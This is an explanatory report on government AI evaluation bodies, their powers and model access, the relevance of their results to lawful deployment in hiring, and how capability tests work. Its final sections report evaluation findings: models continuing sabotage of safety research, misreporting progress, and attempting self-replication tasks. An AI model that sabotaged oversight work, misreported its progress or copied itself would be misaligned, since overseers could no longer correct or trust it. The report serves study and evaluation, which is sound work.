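# Government AI evaluation centres: what they test, whom they serve, and what their results can say about lawful use

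## Models, systems and deployers: four questions a test might answer

Government AI evaluation centres are public bodies that test advanced AI, mostly to learn whether it could help someone do serious harm and how well its protections against misuse work. The UK has had one, the AI Security Institute (AISI), since November 2023. AISI tests leading models before their release, but *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to make companies hand them over. Nine countries and the European Union now belong to an international network of such bodies.

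Most organisations that use AI are in a different position. An employer, council, police force or hospital buys a product, uses it and is responsible for the results. If the product rejects a job applicant, the employer may have to show that its own use of the product was lawful. A public test result about the underlying AI looks like evidence of that, and its strength depends on exactly what the testers tested.

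### From model to system

A general-purpose model is an AI model that a developer trains without a single task in mind and that other firms use to build many different products. The best known are large language models (LLMs), which take in text and produce text. *Article 3*, the definitions page of the European Commission's guide to the EU's AI Act, gives the legal definition, under which such a model shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems.

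Office workers usually use a model as part of an AI system, which combines the model with instructions, data, tools, settings and a user interface. The system's builder may connect the model to the organisation's documents so that its answers draw on them. The builder may also add filters that block certain inputs and outputs, or tools that let the model send an email or change a record. The European Commission counts even the interface as a component of a system, so it regards an AI agent (a model that takes actions through software) as a system in most cases.

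The same fault in a model can cause different problems depending on the system around it. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) traces one fault, the tendency of models to make things up, through several settings. A bare model may state a false historical fact, a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy, and a system with power to act may pay the wrong person.

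The developer trains the model and makes it available. The deployer uses an AI system in its own work and answers for that use. Often a supplier between them pays for access to a model and builds a product on it; the AI Act calls this supplier a "downstream provider". The Act calls both developers and suppliers "providers", and an organisation that builds a system in-house and puts it into service under its own name is both a provider and a deployer.

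The Act also gives every AI system an "intended purpose", which is the use its provider has in mind, including the specific context and conditions. Its definition of a general-purpose model includes no intended purpose, since such a model is meant for many uses. Testers who have only the model must therefore choose a use to test it against, or test something more abstract.

### What an evaluation is

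An evaluation has a task, a rule for scoring the results, a set of conditions and a claim that someone draws from the score. NAAIMES, the international network of state institutes, uses a narrower definition in its guide for independent testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide defines an evaluation as a set of tasks that testers present to a model, and it doesn't cover how to interpret the results. The claim belongs in the definition because interpretation matters most to a deployer.

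An experiment on hiring shows how much each part matters. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, so that every candidate appeared once as a man and once as a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups. They changed the name, the pronouns, a line about affiliations and some descriptive wording, but kept the candidate's past jobs, schooling and skills the same. They then asked five LLMs to estimate a salary, recommend ten jobs and write a short rationale for each version.

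The test compares versions of the same candidate, and the result depends on which output the researchers compare. Average salaries were between 1% and 3% higher for the male versions in every model. The job recommendations alone would suggest a much milder gender difference, since they tilted men only slightly towards managerial posts. The rationales described women with more words for warmth and fewer for agency, but this largely followed adjectives that the researchers had put into the résumés.

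Conditions include the model's instructions, settings and version. Keita and colleagues told each model to act either as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior human-resources expert, and the change of role widened the gender gap in some models and narrowed it in others. NAAIMES adds three conditions that readers could easily overlook: how much "reasoning" the testers let the model do before it answers, whether they left its safeguards on, and which company hosted it, since the same model can have materially different capabilities on different hosts.

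The age of the model matters too. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) put fourteen models in the role of a recruiter deciding whom to call back. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only one from 2023, favoured White applicants by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9. Models from 2024 onwards favoured women or showed no gap between the sexes, and sometimes favoured Black applicants. These results can be consistent with the finding on salaries, where men did better in every model, because callbacks and salary estimates are different tasks and a model could favour women in one and men in the other.

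The remaining question is what claim the results support. Keita and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than "these models underpay women", because the male and female résumés differed in descriptive wording as well as in name, title and pronouns. Where the researchers could detect a separate effect of the name, title and pronouns, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the salary gap. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), an audit of a specialised screening model called JEV, also limits its claim. It supports using JEV for large-scale recruitment screening, subject to fairness audits and human oversight, but warns that its results "do not certify any model as fair for hiring", because the tests measured responses to altered CVs and not what happened to real applicants.

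### Four questions

People who ask whether an AI product "has passed its tests" may have any of these in mind:

1. What can the model do?
2. What will it do when someone misuses it, or when it acts alone?
3. Does this system work well enough here?
4. Is this use lawful?

A capability test measures what the model can do. Testers reword instructions and adjust settings to get its best performance, until they are satisfied that a low score reflects the model's limits rather than a badly written prompt. The results reveal little about how the model behaves when someone tries to abuse it, or what it tends to do when no one is directing it. NAAIMES therefore treats tests of safeguards, of agents and of "propensity" (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way) as separate kinds of work.

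*Can AI Judge You?* (2026), by contrast, tested four LLMs on hiring, using 210 résumés and 14 job descriptions, and found little or no bias linked to names, including Indian surnames associated with caste. But it also found a considerable risk that dishonest candidates or hiring staff could exploit the models to get the decision they wanted, unless the surrounding system enforced its own rules.

Good behaviour under attack does not show that a system does its ordinary job well. A model might refuse every request to help a hacker and still be a poor judge of applications to work in a care home. A good score on a simple version of the ordinary task may not carry over to realistic conditions either. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first ran a simple hiring test with instructions not to discriminate, and found minimal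 bias. They then added details that a real employer would supply: the company's name and location, a description of its culture, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared, in favour of Black over White candidates and of women over men. The models in that experiment are now old, and newer ones may do better, but a simple test would still not reveal bias that appears only when such details are added.

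Organisations testing real products seem to have reached a similar view. In *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean body that promotes AI testing, describes a pilot in which 17 deployers worked with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation later reported in *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) that participants rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks except to check for harmful content in public-facing products. Most often they wrote test data for the particular use. In *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) asks public bodies to evaluate the model and test the whole system, and warns that AI may do well in a lab and fail in real conditions.

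A system that works well may still be used unlawfully. *Meaningful human involvement*, published by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a recruitment tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green and shows the manager the candidate's answers. The manager reads the green applications carefully but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, the tool alone has decided the red cases, so legal safeguards for automated decisions apply. They would not have applied if the manager had weighed every candidate's score and answers before deciding. The tool and its accuracy could be the same in both cases. The difference is in how the manager reviews applications, which no test of the software would detect.

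Imperial College London makes the same distinction when it describes what AI assurance firms offer. One question is whether a system does everything it should and nothing it should not, and the other is whether it is legally compliant and appropriate where the deployer uses it.

### A council and its shortlist

A hypothetical city council wants an AI assistant to shortlist job applicants, and a supplier offers one built on a commercial general-purpose model. The council is hiring twelve customer-service staff, expects 600 applications and can interview 60 people. The assistant would compare each application with the job description, give it a score and a colour, and explain both in two sentences. A hiring manager would then choose from a ranked list.

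The council starts with some knowledge:

- the supplier's description of the product, and the name of the model inside it;
- whatever the developer and the state institutes have published about that model;
- its own job descriptions, and records of whom it interviewed and hired in past rounds;
- how its managers work when they are busy.

The council can also ask the supplier for more information. After auditing several makers of recruitment tools and making almost 300 recommendations, the ICO (2024) published questions for buyers to put to suppliers. The council probably cannot see how the published tests relate to its own plans. Crick (2026) writes in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that a prospective user needs to understand a test's conditions, the uncertainty in its results and how far they apply in the user's own setting. The supplier may have changed the instructions,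 added filters or moved to a newer version of the model since the model was tested.

Besides deciding whether to buy the product, the council must decide what counts as a good shortlist. Suppose 90 of the 600 applicants are strong, and the assistant's top 60 include 48 of them. Its precision, the share of the shortlist that is strong, is 80%. Its recall, the share of strong applicants who reach the shortlist, is only 53%, so 42 strong applicants are left out. If the council took the top 120 and found 72 strong applicants among them, recall would rise to 80% and precision would fall to 60%, with twice as many people to interview. No property of the model determines which shortlist the council should prefer. NAAIMES uses hiring as an example of this choice and leaves it to the objectives of the business.

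The council must also decide what its managers do with the scores. They could read all 600 applications, which would lose much of the time the assistant was meant to save. Or the council could let the assistant reject people and provide the safeguards that the law then requires. In *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment?* ("ADM" is automated decision-making), the ICO reports that it contacted 37 employers during 2025. Most thought that their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that 16 of them were probably letting the tools decide. The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO had picked them as likely users of such tools, so the findings don't give a rate for employers in general. They do suggest that an employer can be wrong about whether its tool is making the decisions. In *Recruitment rewired*, its 2026 report on that work, the ICO asks employers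 to apply human involvement consistently to every candidate at a given stage.

Reading the assistant's reasons may not help the managers much either. Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral-sounding justifications for decisions that were plainly biased across many résumés.

A rejected applicant could allege discrimination, or contest the decision if no human took a meaningful part in it. The ICO could ask for the council's records, a trade union could take up the case of staff who had applied for promotion, and councillors could ask why the council bought the product. Their questions would be about this vacancy, these applicants and this manager's actions, but the published test results concern a model that thousands of other organisations also use. How far can a test result about a general-purpose model support the conclusion that one deployer's use of a system built on it is lawful?

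## The state bodies: powers, access and who receives the results

A state evaluation body is a public organisation that tests AI models or systems, or pays others to test them, and reports the results to people who must make decisions. Testing alone gives it no power to punish anyone, whereas a regulator such as the ICO can demand records from an employer and fine it for breaking data protection law. A standards body, such as the British Standards Institution, publishes specifications that firms can choose to follow. A measurement laboratory works out how to measure something reliably enough for two testers to get the same answer.

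This division of labour is old and clear for shop scales. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) maintains the UK's reference for the kilogram, standards committees write specifications for scales, and trading standards officers inspect them and can prosecute a shopkeeper who cheats. A state evaluation body would be more like an engineer who tests a new design before it goes on sale and tells a minister what might go wrong.

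In AI, the roles of testing, measurement and enforcement overlap. The EU's AI Office both evaluates models and enforces the law on them, while the US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of a measurement laboratory. In the UK, the AI Security Institute (AISI) does the testing and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) runs a separate Centre for AI Measurement. No UK body appears to be officially called the "Centre for AI Evaluation".

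### AISI's place in government

Rishi Sunak's government founded AISI in November 2023, at the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where leading developers agreed in principle that governments could test new models before release. AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had set up earlier that year with an initial £100 million. It now has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting top technical talent to government for lower salaries than the private sector pays.

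AISI is a unit of central government with no founding Act of Parliament and no legal powers of its own. Ministers can therefore change its name, remit and place within government by announcement, and they have now changed all three.

The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its remit changed too. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop weapons, carry out cyber-attacks and commit crimes, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. An employer worried about discrimination can therefore expect little from the institute on that subject.

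On 24 July 2026, in *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the Cabinet Office announced that responsibility for AISI would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines No 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office. It also announced an AI Taskforce for the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, housed in the same office.

The move shortens AISI's path to the Prime Minister, but it also puts AISI in the same office as a taskforce whose job is to use AI for growth and spread it through the public sector. Working alongside people who promote the technology could put AISI under pressure to report favourable results or release unfavourable ones quietly. AISI also does some of the government's planning. Narayan told Parliament that it was helping to prepare the official response to incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm, alongside the National Cyber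 Security Centre.

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors sent Burnham a four-page letter and published it on AISI's website as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The next day Burnham read parts of it aloud to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister. In one passage, which the MP Liam Byrne (2026) reproduces in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the directors wrote that developers already rely on AI when building new models, and that this seems to be speeding up progress. They called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involved.

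The directors also told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof the methods will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). At the same committee appearance, Burnham urged nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. His office published the call as *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

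AISI's letter went to the Prime Minister and into a statement of policy in about a day, which is influence few research organisations have. The public could read it only because Burnham decided to release it. No 10's record of the AI Security Institute letter (2026) dates its publication to 30 November, the afternoon of the hearing.

### Who sees AISI's results

Ministers are the first audience for AISI's ordinary test results as well. When peers asked about AI legislation in July 2026, a minister said AISI ensured the government had "the best understanding of model capabilities as they advance" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Narayan similarly said in October that the government should understand the risks for itself and not rely solely on the companies.

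Developers are the next recipients, since they can fix what AISI finds. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI's pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. A developer needs the details of a vulnerability to repair it, and both it and AISI have good reason to keep those details from everyone else, at least until the repair works. The most specific findings are therefore the least likely to reach outsiders.

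AISI publishes only some of its results, in research papers, blog posts and a report on trends in advanced AI. Developers sometimes summarise its findings in the documents that accompany a new model. AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the US. An assurance firm can therefore obtain AISI's tools much more easily than its unpublished results.

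A journalist or a council could ask for more under the Freedom of Information Act, which covers government departments. But the Act has exemptions for national security, commercial interests and information supplied in confidence. Test results for an unreleased model could fall under all three.

### Access by consent

AISI gets unreleased models because developers agree to provide them. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that this voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release, or that a company will disclose an incident. Nor does it guarantee that anyone will act when AISI and a company reach different conclusions about safety. A developer could still release a model after AISI has told it about a serious fault.

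A different weakness appeared in September 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a Politico report of 24 September that the White House had asked the leading laboratories to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. They also cite the Telegraph in writing that access returned after 17 days. That is also the time between the Politico report and the Telegraph's article of 11 October, so the interruption may have been somewhat longer.

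Narayan's statement to Parliament followed on 12 October. He described several weeks of work with the laboratories and the US government to "retain" access, including at a gathering of developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland and in talks at the United Nations in New York. He confirmed that AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models and named one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release issued that day, repeated that the evaluations were under way. Neither the statement nor the press release mentioned the White House's request or the terms on which access had resumed.

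The dispute changed little if the laboratories now give AISI their models at the same time as US agencies, but if AISI gets them later, it may have less time before each release. A seventeen-day delay could take up much of the time between finishing a model and launching it.

The September dispute showed that a company willing to give voluntary access can still stop because its own government has asked it to. Until then, the main worry had been that a company might change its mind. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that firms based in the US and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the most advanced models. Deployers therefore cannot assume that AISI has tested every important model, or that it had equal time with each.

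### The clause in the cyber security bill

The government has proposed some legal powers over AI in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, whose main purpose is to update the rules that protect essential services, such as energy, water and health care, from cyber-attack. In its press release of 12 October, the Cabinet Office said that the government would explore using the Bill against AI-related risks, including the risk that autonomous systems evade human oversight.

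A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, its stated purpose was to help the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. Much of the amendment's practical effect would therefore depend on regulations that ministers had not yet written.

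Elle Smith (2026) gave the clause a much broader reading in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, arguing that it would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. On her reading, ministers could inspect the companies, test their platforms, require them to test their own models, and impose sanctions if they refused. She also objected that the government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little chance to examine it.

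Smith's complaint about scrutiny is strong, but her account of how the clause would work is narrower than her opening claim. A developer would come within the Bill as a critical supplier, for instance because an energy company or a data centre used its model. That could still cover many developers, since a popular general-purpose model may be used in many essential services. But because the power reaches developers through the services they supply, it would fit awkwardly with models that no one outside the laboratory has begun to use, which are the models AISI most wants to see.

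The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also seems to have thought that the clause did not solve the problem. Its report of 18 November, published a month after the government tabled the amendment, still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework.

By then the Bill was near the end of its passage. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) records that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. Four days later the magazine still described the Bill as proposed legislation, so the clause should not be treated as a power that any official already holds.

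Ministers have also ruled out going much further for now. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it legislated alone. His position is compatible with the October clause if the clause mainly concerns the security of essential services, but it would be harder to reconcile with Smith's broader reading.

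Some evidence supports Reynolds's worry. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Testing powers may account for little of the gap of four percentage points between the UK and the EU. The EU has a comprehensive AI law and the UK does not, but the EU also differs in its competition law, languages and data protection regulators. The UK had no law on access when developers delayed or withheld the 7%.

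Even a statutory right might not have prevented the September dispute. The laboratories would have faced a legal demand from London and a request from Washington, where most of them have far more at stake. The UK could have fined them or kept their products off the British market, but a ban would also have hurt British users. A law would probably help more against a company that was merely reluctant than against one whose own government had told it to wait.

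### The Centre for AI Measurement

NPL's new centre has a quite different task. *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a procurement notice from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, sets out a contract worth £10.5 million before VAT, running from April 2026 to March 2030. The department gave NPL the contract without a competition, saying that for technical reasons there was no reasonable alternative.

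The contract has four parts. NPL is to help create new tools for testing AI systems, and to research good practice and performance measures, with a focus on highly capable systems. It is also to help industry develop and check AI assurance products, and to coordinate knowledge sharing among assurance firms, measurement scientists and international partners. The notice does not mention testing unreleased models for ministers, so the centre does not depend on the laboratories' goodwill in the way AISI does.

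The centre's funding is modest, at about £2.6 million a year. In its January 2026 announcement, NPL called the centre a cornerstone of the AI Assurance Innovation Fund, a government scheme that Cavanaugh and Camilleri put at £11 million. The contract is worth nearly as much as the whole fund.

The centre's direct customers are firms and researchers who build assurance tools. NPL promises them expertise, a place to collaborate and a faster route to market. NPL's chief executive, Peter Thompson, also wants the centre to become "an independent national resource". The centre may need to take care to be independent, because it is meant to help firms develop their products and also to help validate them.

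Deployers would benefit indirectly from work on measurement, which could make tests more trustworthy and easier to compare. If an assurance firm offers to test the city council's shortlisting assistant for errors, the council probably has no one who can judge whether the test measures what the firm claims. The work would not show how the council's own assistant performed, and the contract gives the centre no power to make a supplier submit a product.

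### CAISI

When the White House made its request in September, it assumed that the US government had its own testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri refer only to "US agencies", but CAISI is a likely candidate. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce's measurement laboratory. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025.

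CAISI, like AISI, began with voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, giving it access to major new models before and after release. Its budget started small, with Congress setting aside up to $10 million in 2024. The 2025 reorganisation gave CAISI the role of industry's main government contact for testing. It also focused CAISI's work on demonstrable risks to national security, such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and made it responsible for assessing AI systems from rival countries.

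CAISI's access to models affects what it publishes. In late 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, and the UK's AISI released joint reports on one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that found models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, less capable and less secure than American ones. DeepSeek had released its models for anyone to download, so CAISI did not need permission to test them or publish the results. A tester that needs a developer's consent to evaluate the developer's next model has less freedom to publish, particularly if the findings are embarrassing.

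American deployers receive little from CAISI specific to their use. They may get more from the rest of NIST, whose voluntary AI Risk Management Framework is meant for any organisation that builds or uses AI.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office has the legal power that AISI lacks. It is part of the European Commission, which set it up in early 2024 and gave it the job of enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff.

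Article 92 of the Act allows the office to evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has requested from a developer are not enough to show whether the developer is obeying the Act. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models, especially after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The Commission can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

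A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers' duties under this part of the Act began in August 2025, but the powers to evaluate and fine took effect only on 2 August 2026, less than two months before the White House made its request to the laboratories.

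The office's access also differs from the access AISI negotiated. The Act applies to models that a developer places on the EU market, and the office needs a reason to open an evaluation. It has no general right to test every new model before release. Developers that signed the Commission's code of practice have agreed to send the office a safety and security report on their most capable models around the time of release, so the office will often begin with the developer's own account.

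Most of that material stays confidential. The Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets and gives deployers no right to see the office's evaluations. But it requires developers to give technical documentation, including what a model can and cannot do, to suppliers who build products on their models. A council in France or Germany would depend on its supplier to pass on the relevant parts.

A new Commission action plan on cybersecurity and AI would directly help some deployers. It includes a secure platform where organisations in critical sectors could safely test AI, according to *Regulatory Outlook*, a bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke. A hospital or a power company might use the platform, but an employer probably could not use it to check a recruitment tool. The plan also calls for a European blueprint for structured access to advanced AI for cybersecurity purposes.

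### Singapore and the international network

Singapore has focused more on the products that organisations use. Its government supports an AI safety institute at Nanyang Technological University, and its media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, set up the AI Verify Foundation in 2023. In the foundation's pilot, deployers worked with specialist testing firms. This almost entirely avoided the problem of access, because the deployers volunteered systems they already had.

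The deployers were also the first to see the results, which concerned their own products. Everyone else received general lessons and short case studies. The Singaporean work is therefore the most useful of all to the organisations that took part. But a deployer with a disappointing result has little reason to publicise it, and organisations that expect to do badly may never volunteer.

The international network has no power over developers or deployers. It began in November 2024, and its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator (British government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, 2025). Its members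 exchange knowledge and try to agree on how to measure what advanced AI can do.

Members of the network that the UK coordinates can share methods more easily than results, because they have different levels of access to models and do not all trust one another with secrets. Telecompaper reports that the British government wants to limit international information sharing under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. That limit would exclude network members Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore if it covered what officials learned from inspecting AI companies.

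### Whom each body serves

The table ranks five groups by how much useful information each body gives them and how soon. "Ministers" includes officials and security agencies. The first one or two places in each row are fairly clear, but the order of the rest is a matter of judgement.

| Body | How it gets what it tests | Whom it serves, from most to least |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Developers' consent | Ministers; developers; assurance firms; the public; deployers |
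| CAISI | Developers' consent, or download where a model is open | Ministers; developers; the public; assurance firms; deployers |
| EU AI Office | Legal right, with fines for refusal | Ministers; developers; the public; deployers; assurance firms |
| Centre for AI Measurement | Work with firms and researchers on tools and methods | Assurance firms; developers; deployers; ministers; the public |
| Singapore's testing pilot | Deployers volunteer their own systems | Deployers; assurance firms; ministers; the public; developers |
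| International network | Members' own access | Ministers; assurance firms; developers; the public; deployers |

The public ranks low because the ranking concerns who receives information, and the public depends on what ministers and developers choose to release. Everyone still benefits if AISI persuades a developer to close off a route to a dangerous weapon.

Deployers come last for AISI and CAISI simply because neither government set up its testers to answer deployers' questions. If AISI had published research on the model inside the city council's shortlisting assistant, the council could learn something from it about cyber-attacks or weapons. But to find out whether the assistant overlooks good applicants, the council would have to ask the supplier, pay an assurance firm or run its own test.

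## What capability and safeguard tests measure

A state body that wants to know whether a new model could help someone break into a company's computer network cannot safely test the model on a real company. Instead, it builds an imitation network, gives the model every chance to succeed, and compares the result with what a skilled person could do. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, both work roughly this way, and most of their published numbers come from such tests.

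### One test from start to finish

Testers begin by choosing a risk. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of work with more than 30 systems. It covers cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards and effects on society. In the United States, NIST's CAISSI (formerly CAISI) covers fewer risks because it still concentrates on national security.

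The testers then turn the risk into tasks. In AISI's simpler cyber tasks, the model must exploit a weakness in a small simulated system to find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 of these tasks, which AISI uses for comparisons over time. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight need an expert with at least ten years of it. AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

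Evaluation centres keep some tasks secret because a model may have seen public ones during training. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports the developer's claim that this Chinese model ranks between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. But CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI had written.

Testers then try to get the model's best performance, which specialists call elicitation. They give the model tools and a "scaffold", the software that lets it act, see what happened and act again. They also let it use more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Developers may let testers switch off the filters that surround the public version. AISI once spent two weeks improving the scaffold for a single model, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The wording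 of a prompt can also matter. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics when CAISI left out an answer format that the developer had supplied.

A flag is easy to score, since the model either finds it or doesn't. Open-ended answers need a judge, often another language model with a marking scheme. AISI marks laboratory instructions out of ten, and a score below five means at least one essential part is missing. To check the marks, AISI tested some of the instructions in a real laboratory.

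CAISI combines scores from many tests using item response theory, a method from the study of human examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. On the scale CAISI publishes, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise that 50% chance to 91%.

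Scores are easier to interpret beside a human baseline. AISI gave its biology and chemistry questions to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. For cyber tasks, it timed experts on over a third of the suite and relied on estimates for the rest. From these times it can calculate a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task can take a human expert before the model's success rate falls below a given level. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The baseline is weakest for long tasks, because only six in the suite take eight hours or more and AISI has timed few people on them.

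The Trends Report leaves out model names and the details of high-risk tasks, while AISI's later posts usually name the models. The main statistic in AISI's pre-release tests is "Pass@k", the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that succeeds on one attempt in five has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts. Pass@k suits a study of attackers, who need to succeed only once, but an employer needs the right answer nearly every time. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* says that models with similar pass rates can differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress.

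### Inspect

Much of this work runs on Inspect, which AISI released as open-source software in April 2024. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a method for attempting them and a scoring rule. Inspect then runs the model, records what it wrote and did, and calculates the results. The tester can give the model a single question or set it up as an agent with tools, and can score it by checking for an exact answer or by using another model as a judge. AISI has since published dozens of ready-made tests, isolated environments in which agents can run code, and Inspect Scout, a program for searching the records.

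CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as an agent in Inspect, and rebuilt ExploitBench, a public test, to work with Inspect. Shared software makes a test easier to repeat, but testers still choose their own settings. CAISI warns that its scores on one popular software test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, scaffold and budget. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of early July 2026 and 24% in a joint report with AISI two weeks later.

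Inspect can test more than dangerous capabilities. An assurance firm could load the city council's past job applications into it and score the shortlisting assistant's choices. The firm would still have to write the tasks and decide, with the council, which choices were right.

### What the tests have found

In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, and by the time of the Trends Report they completed 50%. AISI then estimated that their time horizon was doubling every eight months. It cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and two models from that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded the faster trend. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten.

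Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed the range once in ten attempts in July. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Models can also rank differently on different tests. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41% on ExploitBench, where models build attacks on browser software. GPT-5.5 scored higher on a set of security puzzles, 71% to 66%, though a gap that small could be due to chance.

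No one defends the simulated networks, and the tests do not penalise a model for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation. The results are better evidence of how the model would perform against small, neglected networks.

In biology and chemistry, AISI tests how well models answer questions and whether they help novices. In biology, the best model scored about 60% higher than the PhD baseline, which implies roughly 61% against the experts' 38%. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the lead was almost 90%.

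AISI came closer to testing the real worry when it compared novices who used a leading model to write instructions for a virology procedure with novices who had only the internet. The model group had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the model group did. A successful experiment takes more than a good plan, but AISI also reports that novices with a model's help can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Those who used the model more did better, although this may be because they were more motivated. NIST is consulting until February 2027 on draft guidance for studies of this kind.

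Autonomy tests measure what a model can do without human direction. Models completed over 40% of hour-long software tasks by mid-2025, up from under 5% in late 2023. On 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers, the best success rate rose from under 5% to over 60%. Models were better at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at copying themselves to other computers and remaining there.

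AISI also studies what models tend to do. In April 2026 it tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research and found no case of one starting to do so unprompted. When sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did.

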